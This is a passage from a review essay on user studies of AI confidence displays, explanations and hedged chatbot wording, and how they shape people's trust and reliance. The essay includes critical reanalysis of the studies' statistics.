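$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\phi_0+\sum_{i=1}^{8}\phi_i.$$

The table shows two invented profiles, leaving out attributes that contribute nothing.

| | Start | Marital status | Occupation | Education | Age | Hours | Total | Probability of high income |
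|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile A | −1.6 | +1.2 | +0.7 | −0.2 | +0.3 | 0 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Profile B | −1.6 | +1.2 | +0.9 | +0.7 | +0.6 | +0.4 | 2.2 | 90% |

The model's confidence is much higher for profile B, but a user can see this only by adding up the bars. Marital status has the longest bar in both charts and looks like an equally good reason in each. Zhang and colleagues suspect that people without training in machine learning did not think to add up the bars and only checked whether the main reasons were sensible. Suresh and colleagues (2020) suggest in *Misplaced Trust* that skill in maths and logic may matter as much as knowledge of machine learning when people work with such systems.

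The researchers compared the nine people who saw the chart with two groups of nine from the first experiment, one that saw scores and one that saw only predictions. People with scores switched to the model's answer more often when its confidence was high. People with the chart switched about equally often at all levels of confidence, much like those who saw only predictions. This difference in pattern was statistically significant (F(8,96) = 3.81, p < .001).

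The experiment therefore gives some evidence that a number is easier to use than a chart that implies the same number. It can't show that the chart had no effect. With nine people per group, it had a good chance of detecting only a change of about 1.4 standard deviations or more in the average switch rate, nearly three times the effect of scores in the first experiment. The paper also reports p < .001 for the difference in average switch rate between people with scores and people with the chart. This is too small, because no pair of groups could have a p-value below about .02 given the result of the overall test (F(2,24) = 4.17, p = .028). The researchers may have counted each person's five confidence bands as separate observations.

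No participant in this experiment saw a score and an explanation together, so the results don't show whether people would have preferred to use the score or the explanation.

### Reasons and confidence on the same screen

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, did combine the two. For each of 200 missions, 131 students chose between two uninhabited vehicles based on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover the vehicle. An automated adviser recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. Students had 25 seconds to decide and then learned whether the adviser had been right.

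In one block of 100 missions, the screen showed little of the adviser's reasoning. In the other, it showed how the adviser had calculated each vehicle's scores and which conditions, such as rain, it had taken into account. About half the students also saw whether the adviser was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They had learned in training that these labels meant 90% and 60%.

Seeing the adviser's reasoning helped students tell good advice from bad, because they accepted more of the correct advice. They didn't reject wrong advice any more often, which is surprising because the detailed display showed the adviser's mistakes. For example, if the adviser had overlooked the rain, the rain symbol was missing from its chart. Seeing the reasoning also made students faster, lowered their perceived workload and raised their trust.

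Students who saw confidence labels did no better overall than students who didn't, and their average trust did not detectably differ. But they accepted "highly confident" advice more readily and more quickly than "somewhat confident" advice, whether it was right or wrong. The shift towards agreeing was large, at 1.01 standard deviations with little reasoning on the screen and 0.72 with the full reasoning. A clear drop would be expected if the full reasoning had made the labels redundant, but the difference between the two figures could be due to chance.

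A simple calculation shows why using the labels may have helped so little. Suppose that in 100 missions, half with each label, students accept "highly confident" advice 10 percentage points more often and "somewhat confident" advice 10 points less often.

| Label | Right | Wrong | Change in acceptance | Change in correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly confident | 45 | 5 | +10 points | +4.5 − 0.5 = +4 |
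| Somewhat confident | 30 | 20 | −10 points | −3 + 2 = −1 |

The net gain is only three correct decisions in 100, because even "somewhat confident" advice is more likely to be right than wrong. Tatasciore and colleagues report that the system in McGuirl and Sarter's icing experiment was right 89% of the time at high confidence and 25% at low confidence. With those rates and the same shifts, the net gain would be about 6.4 correct decisions in 100, which makes the benefit to the pilots less surprising.

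The paper's title says that transparency improves the use of automation and confidence information does not. Part of this contrast comes from the study's design. Each student worked both with and without transparency, but the confidence labels were tested by comparing separate groups of about 65 students. Transparency improved students' ability to tell good advice from bad by 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. If the labels had helped just as much, the comparison between groups would have had only about an even chance of detecting the effect.

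### Evidence that users can read

Explanations describe how a system reached its answer, but users can sometimes check the answer itself. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 people to assess an AI system's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites. For each claim, participants saw the verdict (true or false), a certainty percentage and two evidence documents they could click to open. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of why the system was certain or uncertain, and a third saw neither. Participants then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

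The researchers first planned to ask whether each claim was true. In trial sessions, people often concentrated on the evidence and ignored the system's verdicts and explanations, so the researchers changed the question and added a five-minute limit per claim to draw attention back to the AI. Even so, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. The table shows how often people in each group reported basing their decision on each source, and they could name more than one.

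| Source | Explanation of uncertainty | Explanation of verdict | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 65% | 71% | 68% |
| AI's explanation | 59% | 61% | 34% |
| AI's verdict | 40% | 46% | 38% |
| AI's certainty | 27% | 31% | 35% |
| Own knowledge | 20% | 16% | 26% |

For the group without an explanation, the "explanation" merely repeated the verdict and the certainty in words.

People reported using the certainty score less than half as often as the evidence, but they used 63% of verdicts with high certainty and only 47% of those with low certainty. The gap was 21 points without an explanation, 16 with an explanation of the verdict and 12 with an explanation of the uncertainty. Explanations may have drawn people away from the score, but the differences between these gaps could easily be due to chance (p = .75).

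The displayed certainty may not have caused even the overall gap of 16 points. Everyone saw a certainty percentage, and each claim always had the same one, so the claims with high-certainty verdicts may have been easier to confirm. With only eight claims, two or three unusual ones could have produced much of the gap.

The researchers also chose claims so that verdicts with high certainty were wrong as often as those with low certainty. People still used 73% of correct verdicts and only 36% of wrong ones, so they must have drawn on something other than the certainty percentage, most likely the evidence.

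The percentage may also have misled them. The system judged one claim about windmills to be false "with 31% certainty", and someone who read that as a probability would have concluded that the verdict was probably wrong. Warren and colleagues had calculated certainty from entropy, a measure of how evenly a model divides its probability between the options, so it could fall below 50%, the lowest possible probability for the more likely of two verdicts. On one common scale of this kind (one minus the entropy in bits), 31% certainty corresponds to a probability of about 81%.

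Participants who trusted the system more reported using the evidence less (r = −.29) and the explanations more (r = .26). The link between trust and use of the verdicts is unclear because Warren and colleagues report a positive correlation over all participants (r = .43) but negative ones within each of the three groups. The groups did not differ significantly in trust or in use of the verdicts, so some of these correlations probably have the wrong sign.

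The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reprints this experiment, so the link it reports between an AI's certainty and people's confidence in their own decisions is not separate evidence.

### Pictures that users can see for themselves

In an image-labelling task, the evidence is the picture. In *Calibrating Trust Toward an Autonomous Image Classifier*, Ingram, Moreton and colleagues (2021) showed 74 people 160 pictures with labels from a classifier that was right half the time. Half of the pictures were cropped and blurred. After each label, participants rated their trust in the classifier from 0 to 100 and then kept the label or replaced it.

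| Label | Picture | Average trust | Labels kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Clear | 72 | 87% |
| Right | Unclear | 51 | 60% |
| Wrong | Unclear | 36 | 31% |
| Wrong | Clear | 24 | 7% |

Each participant worked through 40 pictures with each of four displays. One display gave no confidence information, and the others showed confidence as a colour (red, yellow or green), a percentage, or a bar chart of the classifier's five most likely labels. Average trust was 44.7 without confidence information and between 45.3 and 47.5 with it, but the differences were not significant (p = .18). Even so, half of the participants preferred the bar chart, and only 7% preferred the display without confidence information.

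Participants probably didn't ignore the bar chart either, since they spent about 19 seconds per picture with it and 16 with the plain display. It added little for clear pictures, because people could see for themselves whether the label fitted. It could have helped with blurred pictures, but trust was no higher when it was shown.

The lack of effect on average trust is probably not due to too few participants. A rough estimate from the published means and F statistic suggests that the experiment could rule out a rise of much more than five points for any of the three displays. However, there was little reason to expect a rise. The classifier's average confidence was at most about 54% in any set of pictures, and people who saw no confidence information already gave it an average trust of 45, close to its accuracy of 50%. A display that raised average trust much further would have made people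 too trusting.

A better test of whether people used the scores would be to compare their trust at high and low confidence, as Zhang and colleagues did in their first experiment. Ingram and colleagues don't report this comparison, but others could make it from their published data. Ingram and colleagues do report that showing confidence did not widen the gap in trust between right and wrong labels. This suggests that the scores did not help people recognise mistakes, but the paper gives no measure of how well the scores separated right labels from wrong ones.

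### How sure users are of themselves

A user who disagrees with an AI has to weigh its confidence against their own. Suppose the question has two possible answers that are equally likely at the outset. The AI's score is $s$, the user's confidence in their own answer is $c$, both are calibrated, and the two make mistakes independently. When they disagree, either the AI is right and the user wrong, or the reverse, so the probability that the AI is right is

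$$\frac{s(1-c)}{s(1-c)+c(1-s)}.$$

This is above 50% exactly when $s$ is larger than $c$, so the user should follow whichever of them is more confident. If the AI's score is 80%, it has a 73% chance of being right against a user who is 60% sure, but only a 17% chance against one who is 95% sure. A user who feels 95% sure but is right only 60% of the time will wrongly reject the AI's advice.

In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) investigated this with the income task. In their first study, 94 people judged 20 profiles, stated how sure they were, saw the prediction of an AI that was right 75% of the time, and gave a final answer. About half also saw the AI's calibrated confidence. People whose confidence was a poor match for their accuracy gave more wrong final answers, both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. This doesn't prove that misjudging one's own accuracy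 causes bad decisions about advice, because people who are bad at the task tend to be overconfident and also get more final answers wrong.

Showing the AI's confidence did not significantly change final accuracy. With about 45 people per group, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more, so it could have missed a moderate benefit. People who saw the confidence gave fewer wrong final answers when the AI was wrong but more wrong answers when it was right, which suggests that they followed the AI less overall. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found that showing scores in the same task made people switch to the AI's answer more often.

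The two teams used samples with the same average confidence, about 75%. Zhang and colleagues' participants learned how accurate the model was, but Ma and colleagues mention no accuracy figure for their AI. Ma and colleagues' participants who saw no scores may therefore have assumed that the AI was right more than 75% of the time. If so, seeing scores of around 60% on half of the profiles would have lowered their opinion of it. Their study had a group that saw a score without an accuracy figure, which the speed-dating experiments lacked. It had no group that saw both, so it cannot show whether an accuracy figure weakens the score's effect.

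In a later study with 117 people, Ma and colleagues showed everyone the AI's confidence and trained about half of them to judge their own. The trained group practised on 20 profiles, learning after each one whether they had been right and whether they had been over- or underconfident. Afterwards, when they disagreed with the AI, they more often followed whichever side was more confident. They did not switch to the AI's answer more often overall, so the training seems to have changed when they used the score rather than how much they trusted the AI.

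Their final answers were also more accurate, but so were their first answers, which were right 78% of the time. The practice had taught them about incomes as well as about themselves, and the comparison group had no equivalent practice. The two groups were about equally good at picking the right answer when they disagreed with the AI. Following the more confident side also led to wrong answers when the AI was confident and wrong, or unsure and right, which sometimes happens even with a calibrated AI.

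### Agreement as a substitute for a track record

People can also estimate a model's accuracy from how often it agrees with them. If a user is right in a share $u$ of cases, the model in a share $m$, and their mistakes are independent, then on questions with two answers they agree in a share

$$um+(1-u)(1-m).$$

A user who is right 90% of the time will agree with a 60% accurate model in 58% of cases and with a 90% accurate one in 82%. For a user who is right only 60% of the time, the figures are 52% and 58%, so that user can learn almost nothing about the model's accuracy from how often they agree. Judging a model by agreement works for people who know the subject well, but it misleads people who wrongly think they do.

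In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) tested whether people judge models by how often the models agree with them, using the speed-dating task without confidence scores. In a pilot study, 315 people predicted the outcomes of dates and rated how sure they were. The researchers used these responses to pick 20 cases where most people would confidently give the same answer. In the first experiment, one group's model agreed with the majority on 40% of these cases, another's on 70% and a third's on all of them. Participants received no information about accuracy. All groups then saw the same ten further cases, where how much people relied on the model depended significantly on how often it had agreed with them before.

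In the second experiment, participants learned after the first 20 cases that the model had been right on either 50% or 80% of them. From then on, their reliance depended mainly on that figure, and the earlier agreement no longer had a significant effect.

Lu and Yin's experiments show that an accuracy figure can displace agreement, a cue that people rely on when they have nothing better. A year later, Rechkemmer and Yin suggested, rather than measured, a similar pattern for confidence scores. Agreement is useful mainly as an estimate of overall accuracy, so an accuracy figure makes it largely redundant. Confidence scores may not be displaced in the same way, because they also distinguish one case from another, which an accuracy figure can't do.

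In a third experiment, the effect of agreement also depended on the cases where people and the model disagreed. Confident disagreements reduced reliance on a model that mostly agreed with people when they felt sure, but made no difference to reliance on one that mostly agreed with them when they felt unsure.

These results complicate any test of a confidence score shown alone, because users who form their own opinion can always judge the AI by whether it agrees with them as well. Among the clinicians who diagnosed skin lesions, trust depended far more on whether they agreed with the AI than on its confidence. To find out whether showing an accuracy figure weakens a confidence score's effect on trust, researchers would therefore need to keep the model's agreement with users constant, or vary it deliberately as Lu and Yin did.

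## Confidence expressed by chatbots

Chatbots seldom display a confidence score or an accuracy figure. They may express confidence in words, such as "I'm fairly sure it's Lisbon", but more often they answer without mentioning doubt. The large language model behind a chatbot writes by repeatedly choosing the next word, or part of a word, based on how likely each option is to come next. These probabilities can be low for a correct answer because there are many ways to phrase it. The model produces the words "I'm sure" through the same process, so they don't necessarily match how likely the answer is to be right.

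Researchers can still get something like a classifier's score from a language model. For a multiple-choice question, they read the probabilities the model assigns to the letters A to D. For an open question, they show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and take the probability of "true". They can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) used a separate prompt to ask how likely the answer was to be correct, as a whole number from 0 to 100. The numbers tracked the model's commitment to its answer more closely than whether the answer was correct.

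Readers respond strongly to confident phrases, wherever these come from. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer after different openings:

| Opening words | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| I'm not sure, maybe it's | 4% |
| While there is some uncertainty, I would guess | 16% |
| I'm pretty sure it's | 52% |
| I'm fairly sure it's | 68% |
| I would answer it's | 68% |
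| I'm sure it's | 88% |
| I am certain it's | 96% |

All the rates are multiples of 4%, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase. With so few, the difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" could easily be chance, though the difference between "not sure" and "certain" is unlikely to be. People relied on "I would answer it's", which makes no claim about confidence, about as often as on "fairly sure", so an answer without a hedge can still convey confidence.

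### Measuring the gap between model and reader

The people in that study judged phrases in a simulated trivia task, without real model output. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) used real answers and explanations from three models that are now old. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia. In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 questions with the model's answer and its ordinary explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. They did not see the model's internal probability.

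The researchers compared the readers' estimates with the model's own confidence using the expected calibration error and the AUC. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. If a reader gives three correct answers 90%, 80% and 60%, and two wrong ones 70% and 50%, the correct answer has the higher number in five of the six possible pairs. The AUC is then 5/6, or 0.83, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

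| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Calibration error (points)** | | | |
| Model's own confidence | 10.4 | 15.4 | 14.1 |
| Readers, ordinary explanations | 26.4 | 29.1 | 16.5 |
| Readers, wording matched to the model's confidence | 15.0 | 22.5 | 11.1 |
| **AUC** | | | |
| Model's own confidence | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Readers, ordinary explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Readers, wording matched to the model's confidence | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

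When readers saw ordinary explanations, they could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, although the model's internal probabilities separated them moderately well. This gap was similar for all three models. The gap in calibration was large for the two models that answered exam questions, but only about two points for GPT-4o. Even for GPT-4o, the errors differed in direction. When its own confidence was off, it was almost always too low, while at least half of the readers' error came from estimates that were too high.

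UC Irvine (2025), announcing the journal version, wrote that people generally overestimate the accuracy of such models. Some of the overestimation may come from the choice of questions. The researchers picked questions spread across the range of model confidence, which left a larger share of hard ones. GPT-4o was right on 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions but on only 63% of those in the experiment. A reader who expected its usual accuracy would have been 22 points too high, even if they had understood every explanation correctly. The drop was 8 points for GPT-3.5 but only one point for PaLM 2, whose readers had the largest error, so the choice of questions can't explain all of the overestimation.

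A chatbot's internal probabilities also limit what any wording could convey. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) cites an average AUC of 0.79 for one well-known method across 30 combinations of model and task. It also describes a realistic case in which a well-calibrated model would have to withhold over half of its correct answers to cut its errors from 25% to 5%.

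### Matching the words to the probability

In the second experiment, 179 other people read explanations that opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Less confident wording clearly lowered their estimates for every model. The researchers had assigned the wording regardless of the model's actual confidence. To see the effect of wording that matched that confidence, they then discarded the ratings where it didn't match. For GPT-3.5, they kept "not sure" ratings only where the model's probability was at most 65%, and "sure" ratings only where it was above 75%.

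The matched rows in the table therefore come from a simulation, and nobody used a chatbot whose wording followed its confidence. The researchers also chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same ratings, which inflated the results. But when they averaged over all possible cut-offs for GPT-3.5, the AUC was still 0.65 and the calibration error 20.3 points, both better than with ordinary explanations. People who used a matched chatbot for weeks might do better, since they could learn from experience that "not sure" reflected low confidence.

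The prompt asked the model to explain why it was not sure, so its explanations gave reasons for doubt as well as sounding less certain. In one short explanation, the model first expressed doubt about answer A, which was correct, and then said the answer was D. A reader who lowered their estimate after reading this was responding to the argument as well as the uncertain tone.

Although matched wording improved people's estimates, it did not make their own answers in the multiple-choice tasks more accurate. They chose the model's answer in 82% of cases. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. As in the income experiment, knowing that an answer is doubtful helps only people who have a better one available.

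### Longer explanations

The second experiment also varied length. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while a third version gave only the answer and how sure the model was, in about nine words. Readers' estimates were highest for long explanations and lowest for bare statements. The extra text did not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements, and the statistical test favoured no difference.

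Steyvers and colleagues conclude that readers processed the explanations superficially and used length as a cue. But longer explanations also contain more reasons, so the experiment can't separate the effect of length from that of the number of arguments. It does show that the arguments were of little use to these readers, most of whom knew little about the subjects. People who rated their own expertise above 50% were no better than the others at judging GPT-3.5's answers.

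The researchers suggest two possible reasons why the explanations sound more confident than the internal probabilities justify, but they did not test either. One is that companies train chatbots on human ratings of their answers, and people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations. The other is that once the model has written an answer, the most probable continuation is text that supports it.

### "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear"

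*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) let people look things up, which Steyvers and colleagues had told their trivia readers not to do. In September 2023, 404 people answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions, using any resources they liked. Three of the four groups also saw answers, with links, from a fictional AI search engine. These answers were adapted from real responses by Microsoft's Copilot, and four of the eight were wrong. For one group, half of the answers began by expressing uncertainty in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems like…"), and for another, half began by expressing it impersonally ("It's not clear, but it seems like…").

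| | No hedges | First person | Impersonal | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer same as the AI's | 80.9% | 74.8%* | 77.6% | 58.4%* |
| Confidence in the AI's answer (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66* | 3.80 | – |
| Willingness to use the AI (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91* | 3.36 | – |
| Final answer correct | 63.9% | 72.8%* | 67.9% | 74.2%* |

An asterisk marks a significant difference from the group without hedges. People became less willing to use the AI, but they didn't judge it less trustworthy. Their beliefs about its competence and honesty barely differed between groups.

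Kim and colleagues conclude that first-person hedges ("I'm not sure") have stronger effects than impersonal ones ("it's not clear"), but the two hedged groups differed significantly only in willingness to use the AI. Within each group, impersonal hedges reduced agreement with the AI more than first-person hedges did. Agreement fell from 84.7% for unhedged answers to 70.9% for hedged ones in the impersonal group, a significant drop, and from 79.5% to 73.4% in the first-person group, which was not significant. When the AI gave a wrong answer without a hedge, the first-person group was correct 43.6% of the time, compared with 32.8% for the impersonal group. Perhaps first-person hedges made people warier of the whole system, while impersonal hedges made them warier of the particular answer. When asked why the AI expressed uncertainty, 21% of the first-person group blamed its limitations, compared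 with 7% of the impersonal group.

The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge contained no information about whether the answer was right. It could still help, because this AI was wrong half the time and people trusted it too much. First-person hedges raised the share of correct final answers by 8.4 points where the AI was wrong and lowered it by 3.0 points where the AI was right. If those effects stayed the same for an AI with accuracy $a$, hedging would pay off only when

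$$8.4\,(1-a) > 3.0\,a, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad a < 74\%.$$

For impersonal hedges, with effects of 15.2 and 11.7 points, the limit is about 57%. These estimates are rough, but they suggest that random hedging would make people less accurate with any reasonably good chatbot, while hedges that appeared mainly on wrong answers could do much better.

Across the three groups with AI answers, people reported reading the linked sources in roughly two thirds of cases but clicked on a link in only about one third. One participant said it was enough for a link's title to agree with the answer. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* cites earlier experiments showing that access to sources can help people spot wrong answers, but that citations can also raise trust when they support the answer only weakly.

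### Robots and algorithms in the laboratory, chatbots in the news

*Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports research from the University of Waterloo and University College London about people's faith in AI. The study included no chatbots, and its agents did not talk. News outlets covered the research that year, and HotHardware's *The Confidence Trap* presented it as a study of trust in chatbots and the accuracy of "smooth-talking AI".

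The paper's seven experiments had 506 participants in total. In most of them, an agent chose which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern. Participants watched each choice appear and rated how confident the agent seemed from 0 to 100. They believed they were watching another person in some blocks of trials and a machine in others, but the same formulas generated the behaviour of both.

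| Task and description of the machine | Machine's perceived confidence | Person's perceived confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Images, robot with human-like timing | 54.2 | 45.7 |
| Images, robot with fast, regular timing | 64.2 | 52.1 |
| Images, "computer algorithm" | 56.8 | 48.0 |
| Which country has more people, algorithm | 63.2 | 59.1 |
| Emotions in faces, algorithm | 69.9 | 70.3 |

People saw more confidence in faster choices. They also saw more confidence in a machine than in a person who behaved identically, except when the task was reading emotions. This comparison doesn't show that anyone overestimated how often the machine was right. At the end of each experiment except the one on emotions, participants rated the machine as more trustworthy and more competent, but perceived confidence correlated only modestly with trust (between 0.2 and 0.4).

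In one experiment, 52 participants made a choice, saw the choice of an algorithm or a person, and could then switch. Colombatto and Fleming report that people switched more often for the algorithm (estimate 1.87) than for the person (0.45). If these are log-odds, as the analysis implies, they correspond to switching in 87% and 61% of disagreements, yet people switched in only 29.5% of disagreements overall. The estimates would fit that overall rate if they described how often people kept their own answers, but this would reverse the finding unless the algorithm and person labels were also swapped. The data are public, so other researchers can settle this.

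The last experiment is the most relevant to accuracy figures. Participants first watched two algorithms with feedback, one right 54% of the time and the other 79%. Both algorithms then made choices with 65% accuracy, without feedback, and participants rated the formerly better one as more confident (58.9 against 55.1). A track record therefore changes how confident a system appears, even when its behaviour stays the same. Track record and confidence are harder to distinguish when users have to infer the confidence than when they see it as a number on the screen.

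### Percentages, labels and a revealed answer

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) compared numbers with words on a much larger scale. Each of 5,151 American AI users saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or medication. The answer was right for some people and wrong for others. Some saw no indicator or only source icons. The rest saw high or low confidence shown as a label, a more prominent bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), or a sentence in the answer such as "Plant experts agree", accompanied by source icons.

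High confidence raised the answer's perceived accuracy from 3.62 to 3.77 on a five-point scale, or about 0.16 standard deviations. The effect was not detectably different when the confidence was given as a number rather than in words. Averaged over high and low confidence, trust was slightly higher with labels than with percentages (d = 0.13), but no indicator produced significantly different trust from an answer without one.

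In preliminary interviews with eight people, most preferred percentages because they seemed exact, but they disagreed about what the percentage meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the source. One thought high confidence meant that the chatbot had already checked its answer. Someone who believes that has less reason to check the answer than someone who reads 85% as a 15% chance of error.

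The participants then learned whether the answer had been right. Trust in the chatbot was almost two standard deviations higher among those who had received a right answer than among those who had received a wrong one, and the type of indicator no longer made a detectable difference. This gap in trust came from a single answer, which is very weak evidence of a chatbot's general accuracy.

Warren and colleagues also report that after an error, trust fell by 0.57 points when the chatbot had expressed high confidence and by 0.41 points when it had expressed low confidence. They suggest that people judge confident errors especially harshly, but the overall figures don't establish this. If high confidence had initially raised trust by about 0.15 points, as it did for perceived accuracy, both groups would have ended at about the same level. In a backlash like the one against confident witnesses,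 people would trust the confident chatbot less than the cautious one after the error, and the paper does not report that comparison.

Showing uncertainty in finer detail can have unexpected effects. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared uncertainty displayed for individual words, for relations between parts of an answer, and for the whole answer. Showing it for individual words made people agree with the AI more often. Showing it for relations made them click fewer links and search the web less, but did not raise agreement. Perhaps people treated the parts without a warning as verified.

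### Do chatbots show confidence alone?

Chatbot users often see a chatbot's expressed confidence without any other indicator of its performance. Rechkemmer and Yin thought a confidence score might influence trust most under this condition. But users also bring expectations from earlier use. Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 people who used AI at least monthly, and 81% had noticed inaccurate information from a chatbot in the previous 30 days. Respondents rated chatbot answers as moderately accurate, at 3.4 out of 5.

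Users' experience with a chatbot is a form of observed accuracy, but a distorted one, because people count only the errors they notice. If a chatbot is right 80% of the time and a user catches half of its mistakes, it will seem to be right 90% of the time. That experience also comes from a mix of tasks. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, the researcher Oppenheimer would expect perfect calibration on the population of London, which a chatbot can look up, but his study asked about matters such as future Academy Award winners. A user who has mostly asked about facts a chatbot can look up may trust it too much on questions like those in the study.

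The experiments give the conjecture only mixed support. In Steyvers and colleagues' study, hedges changed belief, but so did scores in the speed-dating experiment, which displayed accuracy figures. Kim and colleagues' results support the conjecture more strongly, because hedges reduced agreement, while the speed-dating scores hardly affected it. But Warren and colleagues also showed no accuracy figure, and their confidence indicators had only a small effect on perceived accuracy.

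The range of confidence each person saw may explain this pattern better. Participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study saw all three levels of wording, and those in Kim and colleagues' study saw hedged and unhedged answers side by side. Participants in Warren and colleagues' study saw only one answer, so they had nothing to compare it with. The studies also differ in their tasks, measures and wording, so we can't tell from this comparison which of the two explanations is right.

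None of these studies varied whether people saw an accuracy figure beside the chatbot's wording. *Believing the Machine* (Shipton, Hartley and colleagues, 2026) proposes three experiments with ChatGPT-style answers, the last of which examines accuracy together with confidence, but there are no results yet. Researchers testing the conjecture with chatbots should also ask users beforehand how often they expect the chatbot to be right, since the same accuracy figure can raise one person's expectations and lower another's.
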